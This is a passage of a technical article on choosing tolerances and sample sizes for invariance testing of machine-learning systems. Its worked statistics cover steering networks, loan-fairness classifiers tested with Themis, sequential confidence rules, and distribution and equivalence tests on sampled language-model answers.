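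Publishing all four grades partly makes up for this, because readers who disagree with the cut-off can apply another. The next table shows the results for the same images with a different cut-off.

| Detector's training images | Confidence change above 0.01 | Above 0.05 | Above 0.10 | Position change above 0.01 | Above 0.05 | Above 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black screws only | 65.1% | 17.8% | 7.3% | 70.4% | 10.5% | 0.1% |
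| Screws and other objects | 57.3% | 9.8% | 2.6% | 75.0% | 17.5% | 2.6% |
| Extended with screw fixtures | 9.0% | 0.9% | 0.02% | 22.8% | 0.02% | 0% |

The violation rates vary greatly with the cut-off, but the detectors stay in the same order, and the third is the most stable in every column. This doesn't prove that it is the best, because the researchers tested each detector on photographs from its own training data, and the third had only 71 photographs, each edited 400 times. The percentages also don't estimate how often violations would occur in a workshop, because the search was designed to find violations.

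The position measure has the same weakness as DeepTest's rule, because it compares each box with the correct answer. If a box shifts from slightly left of a screw to equally far right of it, the overlap stays the same, so the measured change is zero.

A fixed tolerance on overlap also allows larger objects to shift farther. If a square box that fits perfectly slides sideways by 2.6% of its width, the overlap drops by 0.05. That is a shift of 0.13 mm for a screw head 5 mm across and 1.3 mm for a part 50 mm across. Whether a screwdriver reaches the screw depends on the distance in millimeters. Scaling the tolerance to the object makes more sense when its size in the image varies for reasons that don't matter. *Metamorphic Testing for Pose Estimation Systems* (2025), which tests software that locates people's joints in pictures, sets its tolerance as a percentage of the distance between the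 person's shoulders, so that standing closer to the camera makes no difference. It also plots the share of violations over a range of tolerances.

### Avoiding a numerical tolerance

Some testers of image classifiers avoid choosing a tolerance by counting only changed labels. In *To What Extent Do DNN-based Image Classification Models Make Unreliable Inferences?*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2021), a different team from DeepTest's, tested whether classifiers rely on the background of a photograph. They painted everything outside the object's box a plain color and checked whether the top label stayed the same. They chose this extreme edit so that they could use a simple criterion. With a subtler edit, they would have had to work out how much of the image's content it destroyed and how much the output could reasonably change in response.

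Across 18 classifiers, between 8.8% and 18.8% of correctly classified photographs got a different label. Some of these labels may have changed because the object looks strange on a blank background rather than because the classifier relied on the original background.

The test still contains a hidden tolerance. The researchers made three copies of each photograph, with black, gray and white backgrounds, and recorded a violation only if at least two copies changed label. They repeated the test on one classifier, VGG16, with 15 colors and required eight changed labels. The two versions agreed on 95% of the photographs, and the researchers concluded that three colors were enough. But the violation rate rose from 15.1% to 18.6%, which is a big difference when comparing the rate with a limit.

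A companion test painted over the object and left the background alone, so the output should change. A classifier passed if it gave a different label or kept the same label with less certainty. Because the test set no minimum drop, a decrease in certainty of 0.001 was enough to pass. Allowing no margin is therefore lenient here, although it is strict when an output should stay the same.

### Tolerance from the physical margin

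For a car, the tester can start from the distance it may safely drift and work back to a steering angle. Let L be the wheelbase, the distance between the front and rear axles, and v the speed. Suppose that the front wheels point away from the correct direction by a small angle δ, in radians, for a time t. The car turns at a rate of about vδ/L, so by the end its heading is off by vδt/L. Because the heading error grows steadily from zero, its average over that time is half this value. Multiplying the average by the distance traveled, vt, gives the sideways displacement:

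y = v²δt² / (2L)

As an illustration, take an error of 0.5 degrees (0.0087 radians) that lasts one second at 20 m/s, or 72 km/h, in a car with a wheelbase of 2.8 m:

y = 20² × 0.0087 × 1² / (2 × 2.8) ≈ 0.6 m

A car 1.8 m wide in the middle of a 3.5 m lane has 0.85 m to spare on each side, so it would reach the line after about 1.2 seconds. Correcting the wheels after one second would not stop the drift immediately, because by then the car points about 3.6 degrees off course.

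Solving for the angle gives the largest error that keeps the car within a chosen displacement y:

δ = 2Ly / (vt)²

The product vt is the distance the car covers while the error lasts. Doubling either the speed or the duration therefore cuts the permitted error to a quarter. The table shows the permitted error for the same car if the tester allows a displacement of 0.3 m, a figure chosen only for illustration.

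| Speed | Error lasts 0.5 s | Error lasts 1 s | Error lasts 2 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 3.9° | 0.96° | 0.24° |
| 20 m/s | 0.96° | 0.24° | 0.06° |
| 30 m/s | 0.43° | 0.11° | 0.03° |

No single tolerance in degrees works for all of these cases. A tolerance of 0.9 degrees is acceptable for half a second at 20 m/s, but almost four times too loose for a full second at that speed. By the same formula, a steering error of 12.5 degrees, which is Rambo's tolerance and the tightest of the three in the DeepTest study, would move this car about a meter sideways in one second at 5 m/s.

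### From single images to driving

The formula assumes a constant, uncorrected error. In use, a steering network receives many images per second and may steer back. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) point out in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* that random errors to the left and right may only make a car wobble slightly, while a steady bias to one side leads to a crash. Rain can last for the whole drive, so if it shifts the steering to the left in one image, it may well do the same in the next hundred. A tester should therefore use consecutive images and record both the direction and size of each change.

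Small steering errors can add up even when the network has the chance to correct them. Ul Haq and colleagues tested two steering networks on 50 simulated scenarios each, first on recorded images and then with the network driving. In one scenario, the steering error was below 1 degree on every image, yet the car ended up more than 1.5 m from the center of its lane. For the overall comparison, they accepted an average steering error below 2.5 degrees and a distance from the lane center below about 1 m, limits they based on "common sense and experience".

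| Network | Scenarios within the steering limit | Of these, also within the lane limit |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 26 | 4 |
| Chauffeur | 26 | 9 |

Every scenario that broke the steering limit also broke the lane limit, but many others broke only the lane limit. This fits the formula, by which a steady error of 2.5 degrees would move the example car about 3 m in one second at 20 m/s.

Allowing for speed and duration does not guarantee a good test on recorded images. Codevilla and colleagues trained 45 steering networks and compared their errors on recorded images with their success in simulated drives. Ignoring the sign, the correlation with success was 0.61 for the average absolute error and 0.39 for the mean squared error. Weighting the errors by speed, or adding up the weighted errors over successive images, did not improve the correlation. One possible reason is that the recorded driver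 kept to 35 km/h on straight roads, so speed varied little. Another is that the sum of error times speed gives the error in the car's heading, as derived above, rather than its sideways displacement.

The two best measures in that study were how often an error exceeds a threshold, with a correlation of 0.64, and how often it changes the general direction of steering, with a correlation of 0.65. In *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) tested both on 82 driving networks and longer, more complex routes. The measures had correlations of 0.56 and 0.22, respectively, with a score that combines route completion and traffic violations. A tolerance in degrees can therefore screen out bad networks with little effort, but passing it is weak evidence of safe driving.

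A tester with a simulator can apply the physical margin directly. The network drives the same route twice, once in clear weather and once in rain, and the tester compares the car's position in the lane at each point along the route. The tolerance is then a distance in meters, and the simulation accounts for speed, duration and the network's corrections. However, each counterfactual pair requires two complete drives.

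## Loan and income classifiers: how many pairs a stated confidence needs

A loan decision is either yes or no, so a tester who changes an applicant's gender can check whether the decision flips without setting a tolerance. The tester still needs to know how many applicants to test before reporting a flip rate. *Fairness Testing* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017) presents a tool, Themis, that determines the number during the test. The user enters a confidence level and a margin of error, and Themis generates test cases until its estimate appears to meet both.

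The researchers tried Themis on 20 classifiers. Some used US census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and the others used German records to predict whether a person is a good credit risk. Twelve of the 20 came from methods that other researchers had designed to avoid discrimination. The classifiers included decision trees and logistic regressions, but Themis only runs a model and compares its answers, so it also works on neural networks. *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama, 2018) reports a related check on neural networks with about 16 million parameters that classify hand-drawn sketches.

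### Group scores, causal scores and flips that cancel

Themis calculates two scores. The group score is the highest group's rate of favorable decisions minus the lowest group's. If a program approves 35% of green applicants and 20% of purple ones, its group score for race is 15%. The causal score is the share of inputs for which changing the attribute changes the decision. For an attribute with two values, this is the flip rate. With more values, an input counts once if any alternative value changes the decision, so the score is a failure rate for whole cases, like the one for tweets with several edited copies.

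The group score compares distributions, so opposite flips can cancel, as they did for message filter C. One census classifier, a decision tree designed not to discriminate by gender, had a group score of 0.52% for gender and a causal score of 11.27%. Let a be the share of profiles that get the favorable prediction only as a man, and b the share that get it only as a woman. Then

a + b = 11.27% and |a − b| = 0.52%

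so one share is about 5.9% and the other about 5.4%. In 1,000 profiles, gender would decide the outcome for about 113 people, but the 59 flips in one direction and the 54 in the other nearly cancel. As Angell, Johnson and colleagues (2018), in *Themis*, point out, a system that learns from data can treat some individuals in one way and others in the opposite way, so that the group score stays low.

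A group score can even be zero when the two groups face different rules. Galhotra and colleagues imagine a bank that lends to a random 30% of purple applicants and to the 30% of green applicants with the most savings. The approval rates are equal, so the group score is zero. But if the random choice is independent of savings, changing an applicant's race would alter the decision for 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of applicants.

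A group score can't be higher than the matching causal score if the tester measures both exactly over all possible inputs, because approval rates can differ by 10 points only if at least 10% of decisions flip. Yet seven of the published group scores are higher. For gender in one census classifier, the group score is 8.90% and the causal score is 7.20%. Sampling error is the likely reason, so the second decimal place in these scores carries little information. Errors of this size can't explain the gap between 0.52% and 11.27%.

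### The stopping rule

Themis estimates the causal score in a loop:

1. It generates a random input, giving every permitted value of each attribute the same probability.
2. It runs the classifier on that input and on copies with other values of the tested attribute, until a copy gets a different decision or no copies remain.
3. It updates p, the share of inputs so far whose decision changed.
4. Once the number of inputs r has passed a preset minimum, it stops if the estimated error is below the margin ε:

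z · √(p(1 − p)/r) < ε

The factor z comes from the bell curve and is 1.96 for 95% confidence and 2.576 for 99%. For the group score, Themis runs a similar loop for each group, with p as the share of favorable decisions. The margin applies to each group's rate, so the difference between two groups' rates can be off by as much as 2ε.

Rearranging the rule gives the number of inputs it requires:

r > z² · p(1 − p) / ε²

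The product p(1 − p) is largest when p is 0.5, so the worst case at 99% confidence and a margin of 0.05 is 2.576² × 0.25 / 0.05² = 663.6, or 664 inputs. The rule requires far fewer inputs when flips are rare.

| Observed flip rate | Inputs at margin 0.05 | Inputs at margin 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 664 | 16,588 |
| 11.27% | 266 | 6,635 |
| 1% | 27 | 657 |
| 0% | preset minimum | preset minimum |

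A margin of 0.05 is of little use for rare flips, because an estimate of 1% would be compatible with a true rate of 6%. McGrath and Burke (2021), in *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events*, argue that the margin should be set in proportion to the rate. For an observed rate of 1%, a margin of half that rate (0.005) requires 2,628 inputs at 99% confidence by the same formula.

### Why the stated confidence does not hold

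The last row of the table shows a flaw in the rule. The bell-curve margin is zero when there are no flips, so sampling stops as soon as the rule allows. Yaacoub, Goldsman and colleagues note in *Tandem-width Sequential Confidence Intervals for a Bernoulli Proportion* that without a minimum sample size, the rule always stops after the first observation, because an estimate from one observation is either 0 or 1. The preset minimum prevents that, but the actual confidence then depends on the minimum, which the chosen confidence level and margin do not determine. If the minimum is 30, a model that flips 8% of decisions will show no flips in the first 30 inputs about 8% of the time. Themis would then report a score of zero with a margin of 0.05 and 99% confidence.

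A larger minimum helps, but checking after every input still biases the final estimate downward. The test ends when an early estimate is low, even misleadingly so, but continues when the estimate is higher, which allows later inputs to correct it.

Suppose the minimum is 100 inputs and the true flip rate is 8.1%. The chance of three flips or fewer in the first 100 inputs is 3.4%. In those cases the estimated error is below 0.05, so sampling stops and the reported range ends at 8% or lower. The range therefore misses the true rate at least 3.4% of the time, although the stated confidence allows only 1%. With 664 inputs fixed in advance, an error this large would be extremely unlikely.

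This mistake is common in other software. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) surveyed tools that estimate probabilities by simulation. In ten of them, the user can set a margin and the tool chooses the number of runs, but only two of those ten used a method with a valid guarantee. Replacing the bell-curve formula with the exact Clopper–Pearson interval does not solve the problem if the tool still checks after every run whether to stop, because the estimate and the apparent precision remain linked.

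### Repairs for an estimate

The simplest repair is to set the number of pairs before the test and calculate an exact interval at the end. Budde and colleagues use the fact that the exact interval is widest when half the results are positive, and choose a sample large enough for that case. For 95% confidence and a margin of 0.01, this takes 9,701 samples. The Okamoto bound, a simpler formula that several tools use, would take 18,445. At Themis's settings of 99% confidence and a margin of 0.05, the exact method needs about 680 pairs, slightly more than the 664 from the bell-curve formula.

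Another repair keeps the option of stopping early but adjusts the rule. Yaacoub and colleagues describe a version that the statistician Jesse Frey published in 2010. It adds a fixed number of imaginary flips and the same number of imaginary non-flips to the data when it estimates the error, so the estimated error is never zero. It also uses a stricter value of z to compensate for the repeated checks. For 99% confidence and a margin of 0.05, Frey's settings are eight of each and a z of about 2.64. If s of the first r pairs flip, the tester calculates

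q = (s + 8) / (r + 16)

and stops when 2.64 · √(q(1 − q)/r) is no more than 0.05. With no flips, this happens after 138 pairs, and the test never takes more than 697. The valid rule therefore costs at most about 5% more than the worst case of the invalid one.

Frey's rule covers one stopping rule with one margin. A tester who might stop for other reasons, such as a deadline or a result that already looks clear, needs a confidence sequence, which is a series of intervals, one for every sample size. A 99% confidence sequence has at most a 1% chance that any of its intervals misses the true rate, so the tester can look at every interval and stop at any point. An ordinary 99% interval limits the chance of a miss to 1% only at a single sample size chosen in advance.

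Bastani and colleagues give a formula for such a sequence. After n samples, the margin is

ε = √( [0.6 · ln(log₁.₁ n + 1) + (5/9) · ln(24/δ)] / n )

where δ is one minus the confidence level and log₁.₁ is the logarithm to base 1.1. Reaching a margin of 0.05 at 99% confidence takes 2,794 samples.

| Method (99% confidence, margin 0.05) | Pairs if none flip | Most pairs needed | Valid confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
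| Themis's rule | preset minimum | 664 | no |
| Fixed number, exact interval | about 680 | about 680 | yes |
| Frey's rule | 138 | 697 | yes |
| Formula of Bastani and colleagues | 2,794 | 2,794 | yes, whenever the tester stops |

The last method seems to require many pairs, but a tester seldom needs a margin as narrow as 0.05. If the limit is 20% and the observed rate is 50%, a much wider margin is enough to show that the true rate exceeds the limit. But the formula is a poor choice for rare flips, because its margin depends on the number of samples, regardless of how many flip. Showing that a flip rate is below 1% at 99% confidence takes about 72,000 pairs without a flip using this formula, compared with 459 using the zero-failure test.

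More recent confidence sequences narrow faster when the results vary little. Ray and Thakkar's September 2026 work on program failure rates combines one of these with mathematical proof. Their tool, DiSE, divides the inputs into regions, tries to prove that the program behaves the same way throughout each region, and samples only where the proof fails. In one test, the event occurred for about 0.7% of inputs, and DiSE needed about 520 runs to determine whether the rate was above or below a given limit. Plain sampling had not produced an answer after 200,000 runs when the limit was within 0.05 percentage points of the true rate. DiSE's proofs currently cover programs with simple integer arithmetic, so only the confidence sequence is useful for a neural network.

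### A pass or fail verdict with continuous checking

Someone who only needs to know whether the flip rate is below a permitted limit can use a sequential probability ratio test, which Budde and colleagues describe as efficient for such decisions. Suppose the permitted rate is 1%, and the tester picks 0.5% as a clearly acceptable rate. A running score starts at 1. Each pair that doesn't flip multiplies the score by 0.995/0.99, and each flip multiplies it by 0.005/0.01, which halves it. The model passes if the score reaches 20.

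If the true flip rate is exactly 1%, the average multiplier is

0.99 × (0.995/0.99) + 0.01 × 0.5 = 1

so the score doesn't grow on average. At higher flip rates it shrinks on average. A score that starts at 1, never becomes negative and doesn't grow on average has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20. The test therefore has 95% confidence even if the tester checks the score after every pair.

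A model with no flips passes after 595 pairs, about twice as many as in the zero-failure test. Each flip adds roughly 140 pairs, but it no longer ends the test, and the tester can continue without weakening the guarantee. A model with a true rate of 0.1% passes after about 690 pairs on average. A model with a rate of 0.5% takes about 1,900 on average, but it would usually fail the fixed plans that allow up to two violations. A bad model may never reach the threshold of 20, so the tester should set a maximum number of pairs and fail any model that hasn't passed by then. This limit can cause false alarms but not false passes.

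### Searching sets of attributes

A classifier can respond weakly to each attribute alone and strongly to a combination. For the decision tree with the canceling flips, a separate run put the causal score at 11.2% for gender, 36.6% for race, and 52.5% when either or both could change. The first two scores add up to 47.8%, so at least 4.7% of profiles flip only when both gender and race change, unless sampling error explains the difference. With marital status included, the score was 77.2%.

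Themis can search for all sets of attributes whose score exceeds a threshold. The 13 census attributes form 8,191 sets, and the 20 credit attributes form more than a million. Testing them all would be slow, and each test adds a chance of error that needs its own correction.

Adding an attribute to a set can't lower its causal score. If changing race flips a decision, the same change is still available when the tester may also change gender and age. Themis therefore starts with single attributes and moves on to larger sets. When a set exceeds the threshold, Themis skips every larger set that contains it, because those must exceed the threshold too. If a single census attribute exceeds the threshold, Themis skips 4,095 larger sets. Galhotra and colleagues prove that adding an attribute can't lower a set's group score either.

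At a threshold of 75%, with 99% confidence and a margin of 0.05, this pruning cut the number of tests for causal scores by an average factor of 148. A few very large reductions pull that average up. Half of the published factors are 30 or lower, and the geometric mean, which gives less weight to extremes, is 26.4. For one census classifier, the number of tests fell from 205,000 to 279, but for another it fell only from 235,625 to 200,528.

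Pruning saves the most tests on the worst models. The classifier that needed only 279 tests changed its decision for 98.1% of profiles when race and country of origin could vary. If no set of attributes exceeds the threshold, nothing can be pruned, so a tester who hopes to approve a model should plan for the full search.

Some of the test counts are too small to support the stated confidence. When the researchers lowered the threshold for one credit classifier from 70% to 60%, the number of tests fell from 3,413 to 10. Ten runs make at most five matched pairs. Even if the true flip rate were exactly 60%, all five would flip about 8% of the time. The stopping rule probably contributed to the low count, because its estimated error is zero when every pair flips or none does. Pruning is valid when it uses true scores, but one mistaken early estimate can remove thousands of sets from the search.

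### Which applicants to sample

By default, Themis samples uniformly from an input schema, which lists the attributes and their permitted values. Every income bracket is then equally common in the sample, regardless of what the bank's customers earn. Testers can instead sample from an operational profile, the distribution of inputs the system receives in use. Galhotra and colleagues call a score measured on such a restricted population "apparent discrimination".

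A small program that Angell and colleagues wrote to demonstrate Themis shows how much this choice matters. The program uses an applicant's race and income to decide whether to approve a loan.

| Income | Green or orange applicants | Other applicants | Does race change the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $50,000 | deny | approve | yes |
| $50,000 to $100,000 | approve | deny | yes |
| Above $100,000 | approve | approve | no |

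If the three brackets are equally likely, race affects the decision for two-thirds of applicants. Themis's estimate was 66.9%. The next table compares this with two invented groups of customers, assuming that income does not depend on race.

| Applicants | Share in each bracket, low to high | Causal score | Approved, green or orange | Approved, others | Group score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sample | 33%, 33%, 33% | 67% | 67% | 67% | 0% |
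| Wealthy customers | 10%, 20%, 70% | 30% | 90% | 80% | 10% |
| Poorer customers | 50%, 40%, 10% | 90% | 50% | 60% | 10% |

The program is the same in every row, but its violation rate ranges from 30% to 90%. The group score is zero in the uniform sample, and the disadvantaged group differs between the two sets of customers. To find out how many of its own applicants the program would treat differently because of race, a bank needs a sample that resembles them.

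The tester can avoid repeating the whole test for each bank by measuring the flip rate in each bracket and weighting the results by the share of the bank's applicants in that bracket. The confidence calculation must then allow for the uncertainty in every bracket. Testing also takes fewer samples if flips are proved impossible outside one region of the inputs. Ray and Thakkar show that if that region contains a share w of all inputs, demonstrating an overall flip rate below τ at 95% confidence takes about 3w/τ flip-free samples from it. Suppose a bank's fixed rules decide 95% of applications without using gender, and a neural network decides the rest. Showing that fewer than 0.1% of all decisions depend on gender then takes about 150 flip-free pairs from the remaining 5%, compared with about 3,000 from all applications.

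Uniform sampling also produces unrealistic people, because it draws each attribute independently. The relationship field in the census data has six values, so a third of the sampled profiles are labelled "husband" or "wife". Changing only the gender of such a profile creates a pair in which one member is a female husband or a male wife, a combination that almost never occurs in the data. A classifier's response to that member is weak evidence of how it treats real applicants. The published causal score of 11.27% for gender could come largely from these pairs, so a tester should check which pairs flipped before drawing conclusions about real people.

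Links between attributes also matter for group scores. Bastani and colleagues describe a hiring program that makes an offer to anyone from a top-five college or with more than five years' experience. The program does not use gender, so its causal score for gender is zero. In their applicant model, men average 15 years of experience and women 10. If the standard deviation is five years for both, the program makes offers to about 98% of men and 84% of women. A uniform sample would not show this gap, because it would give men and women the same distribution of experience. The causal score of zero is correct, but it does not show whether the experience requirement is fair.

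Themis accepts an operational profile but does not calculate a confidence level for the result, because the level would be only as reliable as the profile. A tester can still calculate the sampling error for applicants drawn from that profile. Ray and Thakkar assume that the input distribution is known exactly, and leave the effect of errors in it to future work. For a bank whose customers may change, it is safer to publish the flip rate for each income bracket, so that others can recalculate the overall rate for a different mix of applicants.

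## Sampled text from language models: testing whether two output distributions match

A trained decision tree gives the same answer every time it receives the same loan application. If the decision changes when only the applicant's gender changes, gender is the cause. A language model usually picks each word at random from the likely next words, so its answer can change even when the prompt doesn't. An invariance test therefore has to compare the distribution of answers before and after the prompt is changed.

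### Why one answer per prompt is not enough

*Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) gives four sample answers to a request for advice on preventing heart disease in John, an invented 70-year-old smoker with high cholesterol. Two suggested considering cholesterol-lowering drugs and two didn't mention them. If a tester sampled one answer with John's name and one with a different name, and only one happened to suggest the drugs, the name would appear to have changed the advice.

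Counting flips over many prompts doesn't solve the problem. Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025), in *Testing for LLM response differences*, asked the model LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct "RA Fisher was a statistician. Was he great?" and then repeated the question with "R.A." in place of "RA". Over 168,700 answers to each version, the share of "yes" was about 87.0% without the dots and 94.8% with them. (A figure caption gives the second question as "Was he a great man?", so the dots may not have been the only change.)

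From these shares one can work out how often two single answers would disagree:

| Questions asked | Chance of different answers |
|---|---|
| Without dots, twice | 2 × 0.870 × 0.130 = 22.6% |
| With dots, twice | 2 × 0.948 × 0.052 = 9.9% |
| Once without dots, once with | 0.870 × 0.052 + 0.130 × 0.948 = 16.8% |

A tester who compared single answers would see fewer flips after adding the dots than after repeating the original question. If the two versions' shares of "yes" are p and q, the flip rate between versions is only (p − q)² higher than the average flip rate from repeating each version. Here, a real difference of 7.8 percentage points in the share of "yes" adds 0.6 points to the flip rate.

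With some models, the tester can turn off random sampling so that the model always picks the most likely next word. The test then covers only one answer per prompt, and users may rarely see that answer.

### From randomized programs to pneumonia detectors

Software testers met this problem before language models existed. When a program's correct output is unknown, metamorphic testing checks the program by comparing its outputs on related inputs. For example, a sine function should return the same value for x and x + 2π. An invariance test is a metamorphic test in which the two outputs should be equal. In 2007, Ralph Guderlei and Johannes Mayer extended the idea to programs with random outputs and called it statistical metamorphic testing. The tester runs the program many times on each input and compares the two samples of outputs with a statistical test.

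Yoo (2010), in *Metamorphic Testing of Stochastic Optimisation*, applied this method to a randomized search program that chooses which features to include in a product's next release. Reordering the candidate features should not affect the quality of the choice. Yoo's procedure runs the program repeatedly with the original and changed orders and returns "pass" if a statistical test finds no difference between the average scores.

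In *Testing convolutional neural network based deep learning systems*, Rehman and Izurieta (2025) used the method on two neural networks that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. The randomness here comes from training, which starts from random weights each time, so retraining a network on the same X-rays gives slightly different predictions. The researchers trained each network 30 times on the original images and 30 times on altered ones, then compared the two sets of predictions for the same X-ray. They used seven alterations, including slight blurring, mirroring and a small rectangle near the border. They treated a statistically significant difference as a sign of a programming error.

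To check the method, the researchers inserted seven faults into the code of each network, and the tests caught six of the seven in both. This 86% detection rate should be treated with some caution, because seven independent tests at the 5% level would raise at least one false alarm about 30% of the time on a faultless program. But four faults in one network violated all seven relations, far more than chance would produce. The fault that escaped in both networks made every trained copy give the same probabilities for every X-ray, so the output was perfectly invariant but medically useless, like that of the classifier that answers "no" to every input.

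### Distribution-based perturbation analysis

A pneumonia network outputs a probability, which is easy to compare, but free text first has to be converted into numbers. Rauba and colleagues do this with an embedding model, which turns each text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Their method, distribution-based perturbation analysis, has four steps.

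1. The tester collects k answers to the original prompt and k answers to the changed one.
2. The tester computes the similarity of pairs of answers. If e(a) is the embedding of answer a, the cosine similarity is s(a, b) = e(a)·e(b) / (‖e(a)‖ ‖e(b)‖), which equals 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction. The similarities between answers to the original prompt form the distribution P₀, which captures the model's ordinary variation. The similarities between each original answer and each answer to the changed prompt form P₁. With k = 10, P₀ contains 45 similarities and P₁ contains 100.
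3. The tester measures how far apart P₀ and P₁ are with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, where M is the average of the two distributions and the sums run over the possible similarity values:

ω = ½ Σ P₀ ln(P₀/M) + ½ Σ P₁ ln(P₁/M)

4. The tester pools all 2k answers, shuffles them, splits them into two new groups of k and recalculates ω. After B such shuffles, of which c gave an ω at least as large as the observed one, the p-value is

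p = (1 + c) / (1 + B)

The last step is a permutation test. If the change to the prompt has no effect, all 2k answers come from the same distribution, and the real grouping should give an ω typical of random groupings. An ω that few random groupings match is therefore evidence of an effect. The tester shuffles the answers rather than the similarities because similarities that share an answer are correlated. Shuffling also needs no further calls to the model, which are usually the main cost.

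With B shuffles, the p-value can't be lower than 1/(1 + B), its value when no shuffle matches the observed ω. The minimum with 999 shuffles is exactly 0.001, so a claim of p < 0.001 requires at least 1,000 shuffles. Code published with *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) leaves out the "1 +" terms and uses 500 shuffles by default. It can therefore return a p-value of zero, although the lowest p-value that 500 shuffles can support is 1/501, or about 0.002.

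The number of answers also limits how small the p-value can be. With three answers per prompt from each distribution, the six answers can be split into two groups of three in only 20 ways, so the exact p-value can't fall below 1/20, or 0.05, however many shuffles the computer runs.

The method can also miss a large change in the output distribution. Suppose half the answers to the original prompt are "yes" and half are "no", while the changed prompt always gets "yes". Two answers to the original prompt agree half the time, and so do an answer to the original prompt and an answer to the changed one. P₀ and P₁ are then the same apart from sampling error, so the method detects no difference, although the share of "yes" has risen from 50% to 100%.

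The energy distance avoids this because it also uses the variation among the new answers. It is twice the average distance between the two groups, minus the average distance within each group. If different answers are a distance of 1 apart, the energy distance in the example is 2 × 0.5 − 0.5 − 0 = 0.5. It would be zero if the distributions were identical.

### The persona experiment

Rauba and colleagues gave nine models a healthcare question, with and without an instruction to play a role, such as "Act as a doctor". Four roles were medical. The other four were a comedian, a robot from the future, a child, and a reviewer for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. The researchers expected the answers to stay stable under the medical roles and to change under the others. The table gives the number of roles for which p was below 0.05.

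| Model | Medical roles with a detected change (of 4) | Other roles with a detected change (of 4) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 3 |
| GPT-2 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3 | 0 |
| SmolLM-135M | 1 | 1 |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 1 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0 | 0 |
| MagicPrompt | 0 | 0 |
| All models | 7 of 36 | 11 of 36 |

If no role had any effect, about 3.6 of the 72 tests would have given p < 0.05 by chance. The experiment produced 18, so some of the effects are almost certainly real. The p-values are not corrected for the number of tests, and a few of the 18 may be false positives.

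The researchers conclude that the smaller models are less robust than GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Gemma-2-9B fits that description, since it changed under three medical roles and none of the others. But Llama-3.1-8B, which they also class as a smaller model, has counts identical to GPT-3.5's, so it doesn't support the conclusion.

The test detected no changes for Phi-3-mini or MagicPrompt, even for "Act as a child", so the lack of detections doesn't establish that these models are invariant. MagicPrompt's ω of 0.26 for the medical supervisor role was not significant, while Gemma-2-9B's smaller ω of 0.24 for the nurse role was. A model's answers can vary so much that an effect of this size doesn't stand out.

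### How the verdict depends on the measure and the prompt

Rauba and colleagues repeated the analysis with other distance measures and report that the results stayed comparatively consistent, but the number of roles with a detected change varied widely between measures. The Jensen–Shannon divergence detected a change for two of the eight roles, two other measures each detected a change for three roles, and three versions of the energy distance each detected a change for all eight.

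The choice of embedding model matters just as much. None of the four medical roles had a significant effect with OpenAI's ada-002, which was used for most experiments, but all four did with each of three other embedding models (p < 0.01). The effects were small, with ω between 0.02 and 0.09, compared with 0.35 to 0.48 for the child role. A sensitive enough measure would probably detect a change in the answers for every role, so it is more useful to ask how large a change matters.

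Each of these results also concerns a single prompt. When the researchers varied the prompt's length, they detected changes for three medical roles at 600 tokens and for none at 700, 800 or 900. A claim about a model therefore needs to be tested on many prompts. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes one way to combine them, which is to calculate an energy distance for each prompt, add up the distances, and shuffle answers only within the same prompt. Because the distances are calculated before they are added, opposite changes on different prompts can't cancel out the way opposite flips did in the loan classifiers' group scores.

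### Finding no difference is not evidence of equivalence

All of the tests above look for a difference. They start by assuming that the change has no effect (the null hypothesis) and reject that assumption only if the data are hard to reconcile with it. Rauba and colleagues correctly state that a non-significant result means only that their measure detected no shift in meaning. Yoo's procedure goes further and returns "pass" for such a result.

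That is a mistake in a safety test, because the 5% level in a difference test means only that an invariant model fails at most 5% of the time. It doesn't limit how often a model that is not invariant passes. Fisher's exact test, the standard test for comparing two shares, would miss the difference between 87.0% and 94.8% about 96% of the time with 20 answers to each version of the question about Fisher. With 500 answers to each, it would almost always find the difference. A developer who wants to pass the test therefore has a reason to collect as little data as possible.

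Rehman and Izurieta illustrate their method with an X-ray classed as pneumonia by 25 of 30 networks trained on original images and 23 of 30 trained on altered images. A test for a difference is not significant, but the 90% confidence interval for the drop in the pneumonia rate runs from about −10 to +24 percentage points, so the alteration could have lowered the rate by 20 points without the test detecting it. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), which audits claims that compressed models perform as well as the originals, notes that a non-significant result often reflects only a lack of resolution.

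Very large samples cause the opposite problem. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports an experiment with more than 11,000 paired trials and notes that, at that size, even an effect far too small to matter would be statistically significant. Whether an imperfect model passes a difference test therefore depends largely on how many answers the tester collects.

### Equivalence testing with two one-sided tests

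An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. Its null hypothesis is that the change matters, and the model passes only if the data rule this out. The tester first fixes the equivalence margin ε, which here limits the average change in some score. If μ is the true average change, the test has to reject two hypotheses:

μ ≤ −ε and μ ≥ +ε

For n counterfactual pairs, let d be the observed average of the paired score differences and s their standard deviation. As *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) sets out for paired data, the tester runs a one-sided test against each limit. The model passes if

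(d + ε) / (s/√n) > t and (d − ε) / (s/√n) < −t

where t is about 1.645 for a large sample and a 5% error rate. This is the same as requiring the whole 90% confidence interval for μ to lie between −ε and +ε.

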